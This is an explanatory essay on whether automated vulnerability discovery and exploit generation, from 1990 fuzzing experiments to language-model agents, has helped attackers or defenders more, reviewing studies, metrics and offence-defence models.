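# Has automated exploit generation favoured attackers or defenders?

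## Finding, exploiting and fixing software flaws

Large programs contain mistakes, and some are vulnerabilities, which let an outsider make the software do what its owner does not allow. An exploit is a program or an input that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is a change to the software that removes one. For more than thirty years, academics, companies and governments have built programs that search for vulnerabilities, write exploits or write patches. In automated exploit generation, a program produces a working exploit with little or no human work on the individual flaw. The latest programs to do this are language-model agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor or a debugger.

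Specialists disagree about whether automation has helped attackers or defenders more. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that is strikingly good at finding and exploiting flaws. In the accompanying technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that "most security tooling has historically benefitted defenders more than attackers." Their example was the fuzzer, a program that feeds software generated inputs until something crashes. People feared that fuzzers would help attackers find flaws faster, and they did, but fuzzing is now a routine part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect that language models will eventually help defenders more too, because defenders will be able to fix bugs before new code ships. They allow that attackers could benefit more in the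 short term if AI companies release models carelessly, and they warn that the transition may be "tumultuous" regardless.

The US National Academies say in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) that cybersecurity has favoured attackers because they need only one usable flaw, while defenders must secure every machine and every way in. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) also wrote that the balance "has long skewed towards the attackers", and warned that AI agents could tip it completely.

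These positions conflict less than they appear to, because Carlini and colleagues make a claim about tools, while the National Academies describe the whole contest. Attackers could have the advantage overall even if every new tool had reduced it. The think tank CNAS makes a similar argument in *Tipping the Scales* (2025), which says that attackers have had structural advantages, that AI has traditionally helped defenders offset them, and that the newest models could change that. However, Carlini and colleagues offer only one precedent for their claim about "most" tooling, and their employer sells the models in question. Other specialists often hold both views. In a 2026 Institute for Security and Technology survey of 111 national-security experts, reported by Cybersecurity Dive, 57% thought AI was helping attackers more in the near term, while over 80% thought it very likely to improve each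 of the defensive capabilities listed.

### The life of a flaw

In *Windows of Vulnerability*, Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000) divided the life of a vulnerability into stages and applied them to records from CERT/CC, a US coordination centre that collects reports of flaws and intrusions. One case was phf, a small program that came with two 1990s web-server packages and let visitors look people up in a directory. It did not fully filter visitors' input, so they could run commands on the server.

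Jennifer Myers found the flaw and posted the details to Bugtraq, a public mailing list, on 5 February 1996. Within weeks IBM, CERT/CC and CERT/CC's Australian counterpart had issued advisories that explained how to fix it. The first known script to exploit it appeared in June. Reported intrusions did not rise much until August, six months after the fix was available, and they continued until November 1998. The script only fetched a password file, and most reported intrusions went no further, although the flaw allowed far more. Arbaugh and colleagues took this as a sign that many intruders were running a tool they did not understand.

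A flaw's origin is often harder to date than the later events in its history. Carlini and colleagues traced a flaw in the video library FFmpeg to a mistake made in 2003, which was harmless until programmers reorganised the code around it in 2010.

Myers told everybody at once, but finders today more usually tell the software's maker in private and wait. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the industry's convention, under which the finder discloses the flaw 90 days after discovery, or around 45 days after a patch becomes available if that comes sooner. Until a fix exists, the flaw is a zero-day. Once the flaw is public and has a fix that many users have not yet installed, it is an N-day, and by then it normally has an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The waiting period works only if outsiders cannot guess what the maker is working on, and AI agents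 have put that in doubt. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, relayed one blogger's account of agents that started with a rough idea of what a flaw was about and found it before the patch was public.

People who find a flaw can also keep it secret. The best-known study of such flaws is *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by the research organisation RAND. It used data on more than 200 of them from 2002 to 2016, and according to the Federal Times, 40% were still unknown to the public when the study came out. The, flaws survived for 6.9 years on average, though an exploit seller told Motherboard that the average in his trade was closer to one year. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* also reported that outsiders had found only about 5.7% of a given stockpile after one year. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raises a deeper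 problem. RAND measured how often secret flaws became public, but nobody outside intelligence services can observe how often a rival service finds the same flaw and also keeps it secret.

A patch protects a machine only once someone installs it. Arbaugh and colleagues wrote that intrusions would ideally fall steeply after a fix, and they were surprised that those through phf went on until late 1998. The decline tends to be slow, they explain, because news of a patch takes time to spread, careful organisations test it before they trust it, some install it late, and some never do. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes similarly slow patching at "trailing-edge" organisations, which run old software with too few security staff. Software that a company runs on its own servers for customers to connect to is a large exception. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* notes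 that a finished fix for such software can go straight into use without the public knowing about it.

### What the tools do

Most of the programs in this history speed up one or two of the steps.

| Step | Tools that speed it up |
|---|---|
| A programmer introduces the flaw | None, though testing before release can catch it early |
| Someone finds it | Fuzzing, symbolic execution |
| The finder reports it or keeps it secret | None; this is a decision |
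| Someone turns it into an exploit | Exploit generators |
| The maker writes a patch | Automatic repair |
| The flaw becomes public | None; custom sets the date |
| Users install the patch | None of these tools; automatic updates help |

The bottom row matters most to anyone who owns a computer, and better flaw-finding does nothing for it directly.

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. The simplest fuzzers use no knowledge of the program's internals. They alter a valid input at random or try extreme values, such as zero and the largest number the machine can hold. *Automatic Exploit Generation*, an article from Carnegie Mellon University, describes a 2012 test of a very crude fuzzer on the 1,168 programs in one directory of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system. The test took about 13 minutes and produced 756 crashes, caused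 by 52 distinct bugs in 29 programs. A crash alone does not show whether an attacker could exploit the bug.

Random inputs rarely satisfy a narrow condition. Suppose a program misbehaves only when 3x + 7 = 1,000,000, where x is a 32-bit number supplied by the user. A fuzzer that guesses x has about one chance in four billion on each try, but solving the equation gives x = 333,331 immediately. Symbolic execution finds inputs by solving such conditions. It analyses the program with unknowns in place of inputs, follows one path through the code, and at every branch adds the condition for going that way to a formula. A separate program, the solver, then looks for values that make the whole formula true. Those values are an input that sends the real program down that path. If none exist, no input can reach it. The method is limited by the number of paths, which can double at each branch. Thirty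 branches in a row may give 2³⁰ paths, over a billion, and real programs have many more branches than that.

An exploit generator adds one more condition to P(x), the formula for reaching the flaw with input x. This condition, E(x), defines a successful attack, for example one in which the attacker decides which instructions the computer runs next. The generator uses the solver to look for an x that satisfies both conditions, written P(x) ∧ E(x). Any x it finds is a candidate exploit, and running it shows whether it works. If the solver finds none, the flaw may still be exploitable along a path the generator did not try, or in a way that E(x) leaves out.

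An automatic repair program starts with an input that triggers the flaw, proposes changes to the code, and keeps a change if the input no longer does harm and the software still passes its ordinary tests. Those tests are the weak point, because a patch can pass them all and still break something nobody thought to test. Adkins and colleagues foresee customers using AI to patch products without waiting for the vendor, and note that this raises questions about correctness, compatibility and liability.

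Language-model agents belong in more than one row of the table, because an agent can read code, guess where a flaw might be, run the program to check, write an exploit and draft the patch. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for exploitation. Its ability to exploit flaws came with general progress in coding and reasoning, which also made it better at patching.

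### Why defenders write exploits too

A fuzzer finds inputs that crash a program, and these are equally useful for fixing the program and for breaking into it. Most exploit generators analyse the executable file, which is what users receive, so anyone with a copy, including an attacker, can run the analysis. *Automatic Exploit Generation* presents the technique as a defensive tool but also acknowledges its "obvious offensive computing implications". The defenders' advantage is that a program's maker can test it before release, using the source code, and can change it afterwards.

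Defenders also have lawful uses for exploits. The Debian experiment left 52 bugs with no obvious order in which to fix them, and Ubuntu, a related system, had more than 103,000 open bugs in January 2013. A working exploit proves that a bug is dangerous, which gives developers a reason to fix it sooner. After patching the bug, they can run the exploit again to check that it fails. Anthropic reports that the volunteers who maintain open-source software face a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, and a report with a working exploit is harder to dismiss. Security firms also use exploits in penetration tests, where a client pays them to break in. Model makers therefore cannot block all exploit-writing without hurting defenders, and Anthropic runs a programme that lifts some of its safeguards for security professionals it has verified.

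### Four measures of who benefits

The offence-defence balance compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with those a defender needs to prevent it. Nobody can measure this balance directly, and the National Academies note that there is no widely accepted framework even for evaluating how well AI systems perform in attack or defence. People instead cite four measures, each of which captures only part of the balance.

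The number of flaws fixed before anyone exploited them, defenders' favourite measure, may be high only because people have started to look. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes part of the recent growth in the CVE catalogue to open-source projects that had never had sustained scrutiny before. Many of the fixed flaws would also have done no harm. Researchers at Talos, Cisco's security research arm, examined roughly 3,700 CVEs in the top severity band and found that 95% had a predicted chance of exploitation below 5%. If RAND's estimate of the rediscovery rate is roughly right, a defender who fixes a flaw will seldom be taking it away from an attacker who already holds it. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* questions whether the search is worth the effort at all. That seems too pessimistic for tools that find flaws by the thousand, since even a small overlap with the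 flaws attackers hold can add up, but it is a fair warning against counting every fix as a prevented attack.

The opposite approach is to count attacks that used a tool's output. VulnCheck, a company that catalogues known exploited vulnerabilities, tried this for flaws found with AI. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck could confirm exploitation for 14 of 1,061 flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery, about the same rate as for flaws in general. VulnCheck's researcher thought that AI was so far more likely to give defenders the advantage. But the count covers only published flaws, so it misses those that attackers find with AI and keep secret, which is the case that worries people.

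Secrecy makes every count of attacks unreliable, and this is the largest gap in the evidence. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues at Google (2026) tracked 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 78 the year before. Google could attribute only 42 of the 90, according to The Record, in *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*, and the company expects its totals to change as old incidents come to light. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) cites a study in which zero-day attacks ran for 19 to 900 days before the flaw became public, with a median of 240, and that study covered only attacks that investigators eventually noticed. Arbaugh and colleagues attributed the secrecy in 2000 to victims' dislike of publicity and to skilled intruders' removal of evidence. Even when investigators recover an exploit, they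 may not be able to tell from its code whether a person or a program wrote it.

Time to exploit avoids some of this by measuring speed instead of volume. It is the interval between a vulnerability's disclosure or patch and its first known use in an attack, and it is negative when the attack comes first. Comparing it with the time users take to install patches shows how long they are exposed. The result depends heavily on which event ends the interval. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) draws on a dataset that uses the first trusted exploit. The dataset's sources include public collections of exploit code as well as the KEV catalogue of the US agency CISA, so the interval can end without an attack on anyone. For this reason, CERT/CC distinguishes the publication of an exploit from the observation of an attack. When records use whole days, a flaw that attackers exploit some hours after disclosure has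 a time to exploit of zero. The measure also leaves out flaws that nobody is known to have exploited, which are nearly all of them. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* counted 1.4 newly exploited vulnerabilities for every hundred new CVEs in the first half of 2026. Installation time is no more certain, because it varies between users. An administrator who corrected phf in February 1996 was safe before the script existed, while one who never did was still exposed in 1998.

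Cost to each side is the measure closest to the definition of the balance, but it has the least data. RAND's dataset provides one figure from before language models, when developing a working exploit took a median of 22 days after someone had found the flaw. An exploit generator could remove most of that skilled labour. The National Academies argue that attackers' work is easy to reduce in this way, while monitoring, checking alerts and installing patches across many teams are harder to reduce. This is plausible but hard to check, because attackers do not publish their accounts, and defenders' costs are spread across every organisation that has to test and install the patch, few of which record them separately. The cost of an attack also falls by a smaller proportion than the cost of an exploit, since an intruder still has to get past any other defences and find something worth taking.

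## Arguments that automation favours one side

Nobody can measure the offence-defence balance directly, so much of the debate consists of reasoning about how attackers and defenders compete. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine published arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and examines how AI would change each. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that the subject is too varied for a single answer. Some of the arguments are better than others, however, and some depend on facts about software that researchers have tried to measure.

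### The case for attackers

The most familiar argument, made by the National Academies, is that an attacker needs only one usable flaw. Lohn imagines a strong defensive agent that finds and fixes a million flaws and a weak attacking agent that finds a thousand. If even one of the thousand is not among the million, the attacker can get in. If both agents draw at random from a pool of two million, about 500 of the attacker's flaws will remain unfixed. But if the stronger agent finds everything the weaker one can find, none will remain, and the attacker needs an agent at least as good as the defender's. The argument is strong only if the two sides tend to find different flaws.

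Repair is also slower than attack, since people still have to test and install each patch, often after a manager approves it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks of release. Lohn argues that defenders have more time to save than attackers, who are already fast, and that a tool that gave administrators more confidence in new patches could help a lot.

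Attackers can also tolerate more errors than defenders can. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that language models' mistakes rule them out of many jobs, but not out of crime. If 10% of attempted exploits fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about 10% of the value. A defender whose automatic patches went wrong that often would soon have to stop using them.

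*Failure got cheap*, a blog post by lucavauda, calculates how repeated attempts raise the chance that Claude Mythos Preview finds a flaw. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD over roughly 1,000 runs that cost less than $20,000 in total, or about $20 each. If every attempt has the same independent chance q of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in a thousand, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 5,000 attempts, which would cost $100,000, have a 99% chance.

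Making more attempts does not help an attacker whose chance of success on each try is zero. lucavauda cites a July 2026 test by the US and UK governments' AI institutes in which the Chinese model Kimi K3 failed to run code of its own choosing on the target in all 41 tries, while leading US models succeeded in 20 of 41. The blogger calls this a wall, but Kimi K3's chance of success may not be zero, because a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries would also fail 41 times in a row about two-thirds of the time.

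Failure has little consequence for attackers mainly when they are testing their own copy of the software. On a victim's network, as Lohn notes, a failed attempt can alert the defenders and reveal the attacker's tools. The argument that attackers can tolerate failure is therefore much stronger for finding flaws and writing exploits than for the intrusion that follows.

Finally, defenders must keep their systems running. Users tolerate few restarts, and a bad patch can do as much damage as an attack. Lohn's example is the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that grounded airlines in 2024. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports near-parity between AI attackers and defenders in live contests that scored teams on keeping their services up, but it recommends that future tests add staged patching and conflicts between software components, which slow down large companies.

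### The case for defenders

The best argument that automation favours defenders is probably that software makers can search their source code for flaws before release. Users never have to install a patch for a flaw found at that stage, so delays in patching don't matter. But this applies only to new code. Old software is already on people's machines, and if it is open source, attackers can read the code too.

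Lohn adds that defenders can use as much computing power as they can afford. A company could easily scan a gigabyte of its own software for flaws. An intruder on its network would risk discovery by scanning that gigabyte there or sending it elsewhere. The advantage disappears when attackers work on their own computers, as they do when they search open-source code or write an exploit for a program they have downloaded.

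A single patch can also protect every user who installs it. Defenders gain by sharing what they find, while attackers who share an exploit risk teaching defenders how to stop it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) similarly argues that publishing software flaws often helps defenders more than attackers, though less so when fixes are hard to spread. Hardware flaws are an example, since the maker may be unable to patch them at all. Until a fix exists, attackers benefit from widely shared code, because a flaw in a popular library is present in every product that includes it.

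Defenders can also stop an attack at any of several steps. After using an exploit, an intruder may still have to get past a firewall, install software without setting off the antivirus program, and take data out unnoticed. If an attack has five independent steps, it succeeds 33% of the time when the attacker has an 80% chance at each step, and 3% of the time when the chance is 50%. An attacker with cheap agents can compensate by trying more often, since 22 attempts at 3% give about an even chance of success, but each attempt gives defenders another chance to notice. Some flaws let attackers skip these steps. Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software that became public in 2014, let outsiders read private data directly from web servers, with few other defences in the way.

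### When both sides find more flaws

None of these arguments settles what happens when the same tool becomes available to everyone. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied this question with a simple model. A system contains N flaws. Over some period the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and the defender fixes whatever it finds. The attacker is left with its own discoveries multiplied by the fraction that the defender missed:

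S = A × (N − D) / N

Suppose a program has ten flaws and each side finds some of them at random. The attacker's zero-days are the flaws it finds and the defender misses. If each side finds two flaws, the attacker has 1.6 zero-days on average. That number rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 0.9 if each finds nine and to zero if each finds all ten. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

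This happens because the two sides' discoveries overlap more as both find more flaws. When both find few, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can use almost every flaw it discovers. As both find more, the defender comes to have already fixed most of what the attacker discovers. Similarly, a wall along half a border gives much less than half the protection of a complete one, because invaders can go round it. The pattern also requires that the defender can eventually cover everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship could do this against missiles, since its interceptors would start to get in each other's way, so growth on both sides probably keeps helping the attacker in that case.

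The same formula can show how much the result depends on whether users install fixes. In a hypothetical program with 100 flaws that are equally easy to find, each side independently finds each flaw with probability p. If every user installs every fix at once, the attacker has 100p(1 − p) usable flaws on average. If only a share s of machines install fixes, the average per machine is 100p(1 − sp).

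| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if all machines install fixes | If 80% do | If half do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 25.2 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 20.6 | 50 |

When everyone installs fixes, the number of flaws the attacker holds rises and then falls, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, but the attacker does not run out quickly. At 99%, the attacker holds about one flaw on average but still has a 63% chance of holding at least one, and one may be enough.

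Better flaw-finding on both sides eventually helps the average machine only if more than half of all machines install the fixes. The average is highest when each side finds a share p = 1/(2s) of the flaws, where s is the share of machines that install fixes. If half do, the average keeps rising until both sides have found every flaw. If 80% do, it peaks when each side finds 62.5% of the flaws and then falls, but never below 20.

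The average also combines two groups of users with different results. For people who install fixes, the number of usable flaws rises and then falls, as the first column of results shows. For people who never install them, it goes from 10 to 50 to 90 as p rises from 10% to 50% to 90%. This second group is actually worse off than those numbers suggest, because attackers can learn from a published patch where the flaw was. If attackers can use every flaw that either side has found, the three numbers become 19, 75 and 99.

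### Do the flaws run out?

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that programmers add no new flaws during the period, which is reasonable over a few weeks but wrong over years. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that real systems keep changing and that even bug fixes can introduce flaws. Suppose that a defender finds half of the remaining flaws every year while programmers add 20 new ones. The number of flaws at the start of each year then settles at 40 instead of falling to zero. Lohn expects AI to increase the amount of software that defenders have to protect, so it would add new flaws as well as speed up their discovery.

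The evidence from real software is mixed. Eric Rescorla's 2005 article *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* found no clear sign that finding and fixing flaws had improved software. A year later, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter's *Milk or Wine* studied OpenBSD over seven and a half years and found that the rate of newly reported flaws fell in the code that was there at the start. It fell slowly, however, and the old flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the same operating system, which suggests how much can remain in code that careful people have been checking for decades.

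So old code can get safer if people stop changing it and keep searching it for flaws, but most products change too soon for that. The model also assumes that discoveries grow in proportion to effort, whereas with fuzzing each new flaw tends to take more effort to find than the last. Garfinkel and Dafoe tried a version with diminishing returns and still got the rise and fall. Their long-run result favours defenders only if tools find a large majority of flaws, and do so faster than programmers add new ones.

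### How often two parties find the same flaw

The other important assumption is that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If the defender has a chance r of finding any flaw that the attacker has found, the attacker keeps a fraction 1 − r of its discoveries. When r is low, defensive searching looks almost pointless, as Rescorla argued, and Garfinkel and Dafoe accept this for low levels of effort.

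RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year supports Rescorla. But later in 2017, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws, mainly in web browsers and Android, and estimated that 15% to 20% were independently rediscovered within a year.

The two figures probably differ because they describe different flaws. RAND looked at exploits kept secret by specialists, who have reason to keep the ones they expect others to miss. Herr and his co-authors looked at reported flaws, often in products that several teams were searching at once. An attacker's hoard is more like RAND's sample, so the lower figure is the better guide to how quickly it would have shrunk before language models.

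Language models could increase the overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that highly optimised tools might find the same flaws more often than people do, since people each have their own habits, and they showed that this would favour defenders. If both sides run similar models on the same source code, the defender has a good chance of finding what the attacker finds. In the illustration, an attacker finds half of the 100 flaws. The defender misses 25 of those when discoveries are unrelated, but only 10 if it has an 80% chance of finding each one. Nobody has published a good estimate of this overlap for current models, and it may matter more than their ability to find flaws.

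### What an exploit is worth

Attackers also have to decide whether an attack is worth the trouble. Carlini and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, express the value of an attack to a criminal as:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit

Criminals have concentrated on popular software because the cost of developing an exploit rises more slowly than the number of potential victims. An exploit for a program with 10 million users costs more to develop than one for a program with 10,000, but not 1,000 times more.

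Automation can make it profitable to attack obscure programs, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each victim is worth $2 to an attacker. An exploit for a popular program costs $1 million and brings in $20 million, while an exploit for an obscure program costs $100,000 and brings in $20,000, so nobody develops the second one. If a tool cuts both costs by 95%, the profit on the popular program rises by 5%, from $19 million to $19.95 million, while the obscure program goes from a loss of $80,000 to a profit of $15,000. There are a great many obscure programs, and their users lose the protection they had when attacks were unprofitable, even though the software hasn't changed.

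Automation can also raise the profit per victim. Ransomware attackers make the same demand of everyone, to pay or lose their files, because studying each victim would take too much human work. In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues had language models search half a million emails from the bankrupt company Enron. A model found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional scanning tool, and more of its hits were real. The model's search cost roughly $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool. Carlini and colleagues expected such costs to fall, and they have since fallen.

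The paper was cautious about exploits for well-defended software. In May 2025 it judged that language models were not yet as good as human experts at finding or exploiting flaws, and so would do little for the most skilled attackers. Mythos Preview made that judgement out of date within a year. Even so, exploits for the hardest targets were still expensive in 2026. lucavauda reports that Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits, offered up to $7 million for a full set of exploits against an iPhone. The offer doesn't show what the exploits cost to produce, but a buyer has no reason to pay millions for something that any criminal can produce cheaply.

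### Organisations that patch slowly

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone think Garfinkel and Dafoe's model does not describe "trailing-edge" organisations that run software. The model covers what happens as both sides invest more, so it hardly applies to a company that does not respond at all, or that responds only after an intruder has done serious damage.

Murphy and Stone argue that neglect of this kind has often been reasonable. There were far more badly protected companies than skilled attackers had time to attack, so a company could spend little on security and still expect to be left alone. In the UK survey, 40% of businesses used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. AI agents remove the shortage of skilled labour that protected these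 companies. Murphy and Stone also expect arrests to deter fewer attackers, because investigators often identify people by their habits, which may not show in an agent's work.

This argument fits the formula for an exploit's value, and it is probably the strongest reason to expect attackers to gain, at least for a while. Attackers don't need to find anything new, since they can often reuse old exploits against these organisations. But the companies might respond faster than Murphy and Stone expect. Automatic updates and software run by the supplier have already reduced the patching that customers must do themselves.

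Two mathematical studies look at what happens while flaws wait for repair. In the first, Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, treat open flaws as a queue. New flaws join it, and each one leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. Defenders have a fixed capacity, while attacks become more frequent as the queue gets longer. In one example, five flaws appear per unit of time, defenders can patch 2.5, and attackers exploit 2.06. The researchers then suppose that AI speeds things up fourfold:

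| Case | New flaws | Patching capacity | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 2.06 |
| AI on both sides | 20 | 10 | 8.24 |
| AI on the attacking side only | 20 | 2.5 | 13.23 |

Yun and colleagues conclude that defenders may need to do more than match the attackers' acceleration. But the fourfold rise in the second case follows from the assumption that flaws also appear four times as fast. Attackers still exploit about 41% of new flaws, the same proportion as before. If AI sped up attack and defence without adding flaws, the model would give a better result for defenders. The third case is more worrying because the proportion rises to 66%.

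The example's exact figures are not very reliable. In the long run, as many flaws must leave the queue as join it, but in the first case, for every five that join, at most 4.56 leave (2.06 through exploits and at most 2.5 through patches). Attackers in the example also exploit two in every five flaws, while VulnCheck counted 1.4 newly exploited vulnerabilities for every hundred new CVEs.

The paper's data on repair times are more useful. They cover 4,410 flaws that Google's OSS-Fuzz service found in 260 open-source projects between 2016 and 2024. Very long repair times were much more common than a simple random process would produce. A project's average repair time can therefore be short even if a few of its flaws stay open for years, and an attacker needs only one of those. The data do not include the time users take to install a fix after developers release it.

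The second study, *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026), shares two researchers with the first. In its model, attackers attract other attackers, as happens when word of a flaw spreads. The number of attackers working on a flaw grows at a net rate equal to the rate at which each one attracts others, minus the rate at which attackers carry out their exploit and leave. The expected number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if this net rate is lower than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and their spare patching capacity, which is their patching rate minus the rate at which new flaws arrive.

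In the starting example, the number of attackers grows at a rate of 0.15, discovery runs at 0.25 and spare patching capacity is 0.20. Defenders stay ahead, and each flaw suffers 34 exploits on average before repair. Doubling the capabilities of both sides raises spare patching capacity to 1.20 and discovery to 0.50, but it also raises attacker growth to 0.55. Discovery is then too slow, and the expected number of exploits per flaw becomes infinite because a few flaws stay undiscovered for so long that huge numbers of attackers exploit them.

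This result depends on which attacker rates double. Cosandal and colleagues double the rate at which attackers attract others but not the rate at which each one finishes and leaves, so net growth more than triples. If attackers also finish twice as fast, net growth is only 0.30, and the paper's own formula gives about 6.6 exploits per flaw, far fewer than the original 34. Doubling the speed of both sides can therefore help either one, depending on which part of the attack AI speeds up. The point about bottlenecks holds in both versions, since extra patching capacity is of little use to a defender who has not yet found the flaw.

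### Giving defenders a head start

In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) assessed marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what attackers could already do. They graded AI's effect on each step of attack and defence, from no demonstrated effect to large-scale real-world use. Most AI attacks on software had happened only in research. Defenders were using AI to detect threats, but not yet widely to decide which flaws mattered or to repair them. They concluded that AI would probably help attackers more in the short term, but that a coordinated effort could later shift the advantage to defenders.

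Their survey of attacks quickly became outdated. Cosandal and colleagues cite a 2026 campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents against recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program. The survey's point about repair has held up better because repair still depends on the slow human steps Lohn describes.

Guo and colleagues expect attackers to gain first and defenders later, because defenders are slower to put the tool to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same order, but in their model attackers gain early even if both sides adopt a tool on the same day, because the two sides' discoveries barely overlap at first. Giving defenders the tool first, as Guo and colleagues recommend, should help in either case. In the illustration with 100 flaws, an attacker holds nine when both sides find 10% of them and everyone installs fixes. If both sides improve to 50%, the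 attacker holds 25. If only the defender improves to 50%, the attacker holds five, and the phase in which attackers gain never happens.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a group of large US organisations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could search their own and open-source software for flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared these firms with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese companies, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers were already exploiting at the time of disclosure fell by about 70%.

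Much of the drop in the exploited share comes from the rise in disclosures rather than from attackers losing their zero-days. If a firm discloses twice as many flaws and attackers carry on as before, the exploited share halves. Mosk found no change in the number of exploited flaws. The extra disclosures do not seem to have helped attackers, even though every disclosure gives them some information. There is also no sign yet that the search removed flaws attackers were using. Mosk suggests it may have removed flaws they would have found later, but a few months of data are too little to show that.

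The comparison has other limits. Anthropic chose the firms, and Chinese companies work under different disclosure rules, although a check against large firms outside China gave similar results. Mosk could see when a maker fixed a flaw but not when users installed the patch. For users who did not install it, the extra disclosures only gave attackers more public flaws to try.

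## Fuzzing, from a 1990 experiment to OSS-Fuzz

Carlini and colleagues used fuzzing as their example when they argued that most security tools have helped defenders more than attackers. Fuzzing is also the oldest tool in this history and the one with the most public data. The data mostly support their argument where developers fix bugs quickly and users get the fixes automatically. The results were much worse for Android phones, where a fuzzer found a serious flaw almost two years before many owners could install a fix.

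### Random input

Fuzzing began as a class project at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where Barton Miller listed it among the assignments for his graduate operating systems course in autumn 1988. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of Operating System Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) describe the tools they then built to feed random input to almost 90 utilities, the small standard programs that come with Unix, on each of six versions of the system. One of the six had gone through commercial product testing. A utility failed if it crashed or if it hung, running forever without finishing.

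On each version of UNIX tested, 24–33% of the utilities crashed or hung according to the 1989 report, and 25–33% according to the better-known 1990 article, *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*. The test checked only for crashes and hangs, so nobody had to work out the correct output, and anyone could repeat it on almost any program with little effort.

*Fuzz Revisited* (1995) reports a second round of tests five years later. The Unix versions from the first study had improved noticeably, but many of the bugs reported in 1990 were still there, even though the testing method and the list of bugs were public. Failure rates ranged from 15% to 43% on commercial versions of Unix, compared with 9% on Linux and 6% for the GNU project's free utilities. Attackers probably gained little from the delay in fixing them, since the researchers could not crash any of the network services,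 which are the programs outsiders can reach most easily.

### Feedback from code coverage

Random input rarely gets far into a program, because most programs reject malformed data almost at once. Coverage-guided fuzzing addresses this by recording which parts of the code each input reaches. AFL, which Google security researcher Michał Zalewski released for free in 2013, made coverage guidance popular. Microsoft had already built SAGE, a fuzzer based on symbolic execution, for its own products.

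Ding and Le Goues describe the fuzzing procedure in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*. The fuzzer starts with a pool of sample inputs, picks one, changes it slightly and runs the program on the result. If the program crashes, the fuzzer reports the input. If the program runs code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds the new input to the pool so that later inputs can build on it. It discards other inputs and repeats the process, often thousands of times a second.

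A fuzzer can save a lot of time by keeping inputs that make new code run. Suppose a program accepts a file only if its first four bytes have particular values. Each byte has 256 possible values, so a fuzzer that guesses all four at random needs about 4.3 billion tries on average. If the program checks the bytes one at a time and stops at the first wrong one, each correct byte makes a little more code run, and a fuzzer that tracks this can keep the input. If it then changes one of the four bytes at random on each try, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the next byte right, and needs about 4,096 tries on average for all four. At a thousand tries a second, that takes about four seconds instead of about 50 days.

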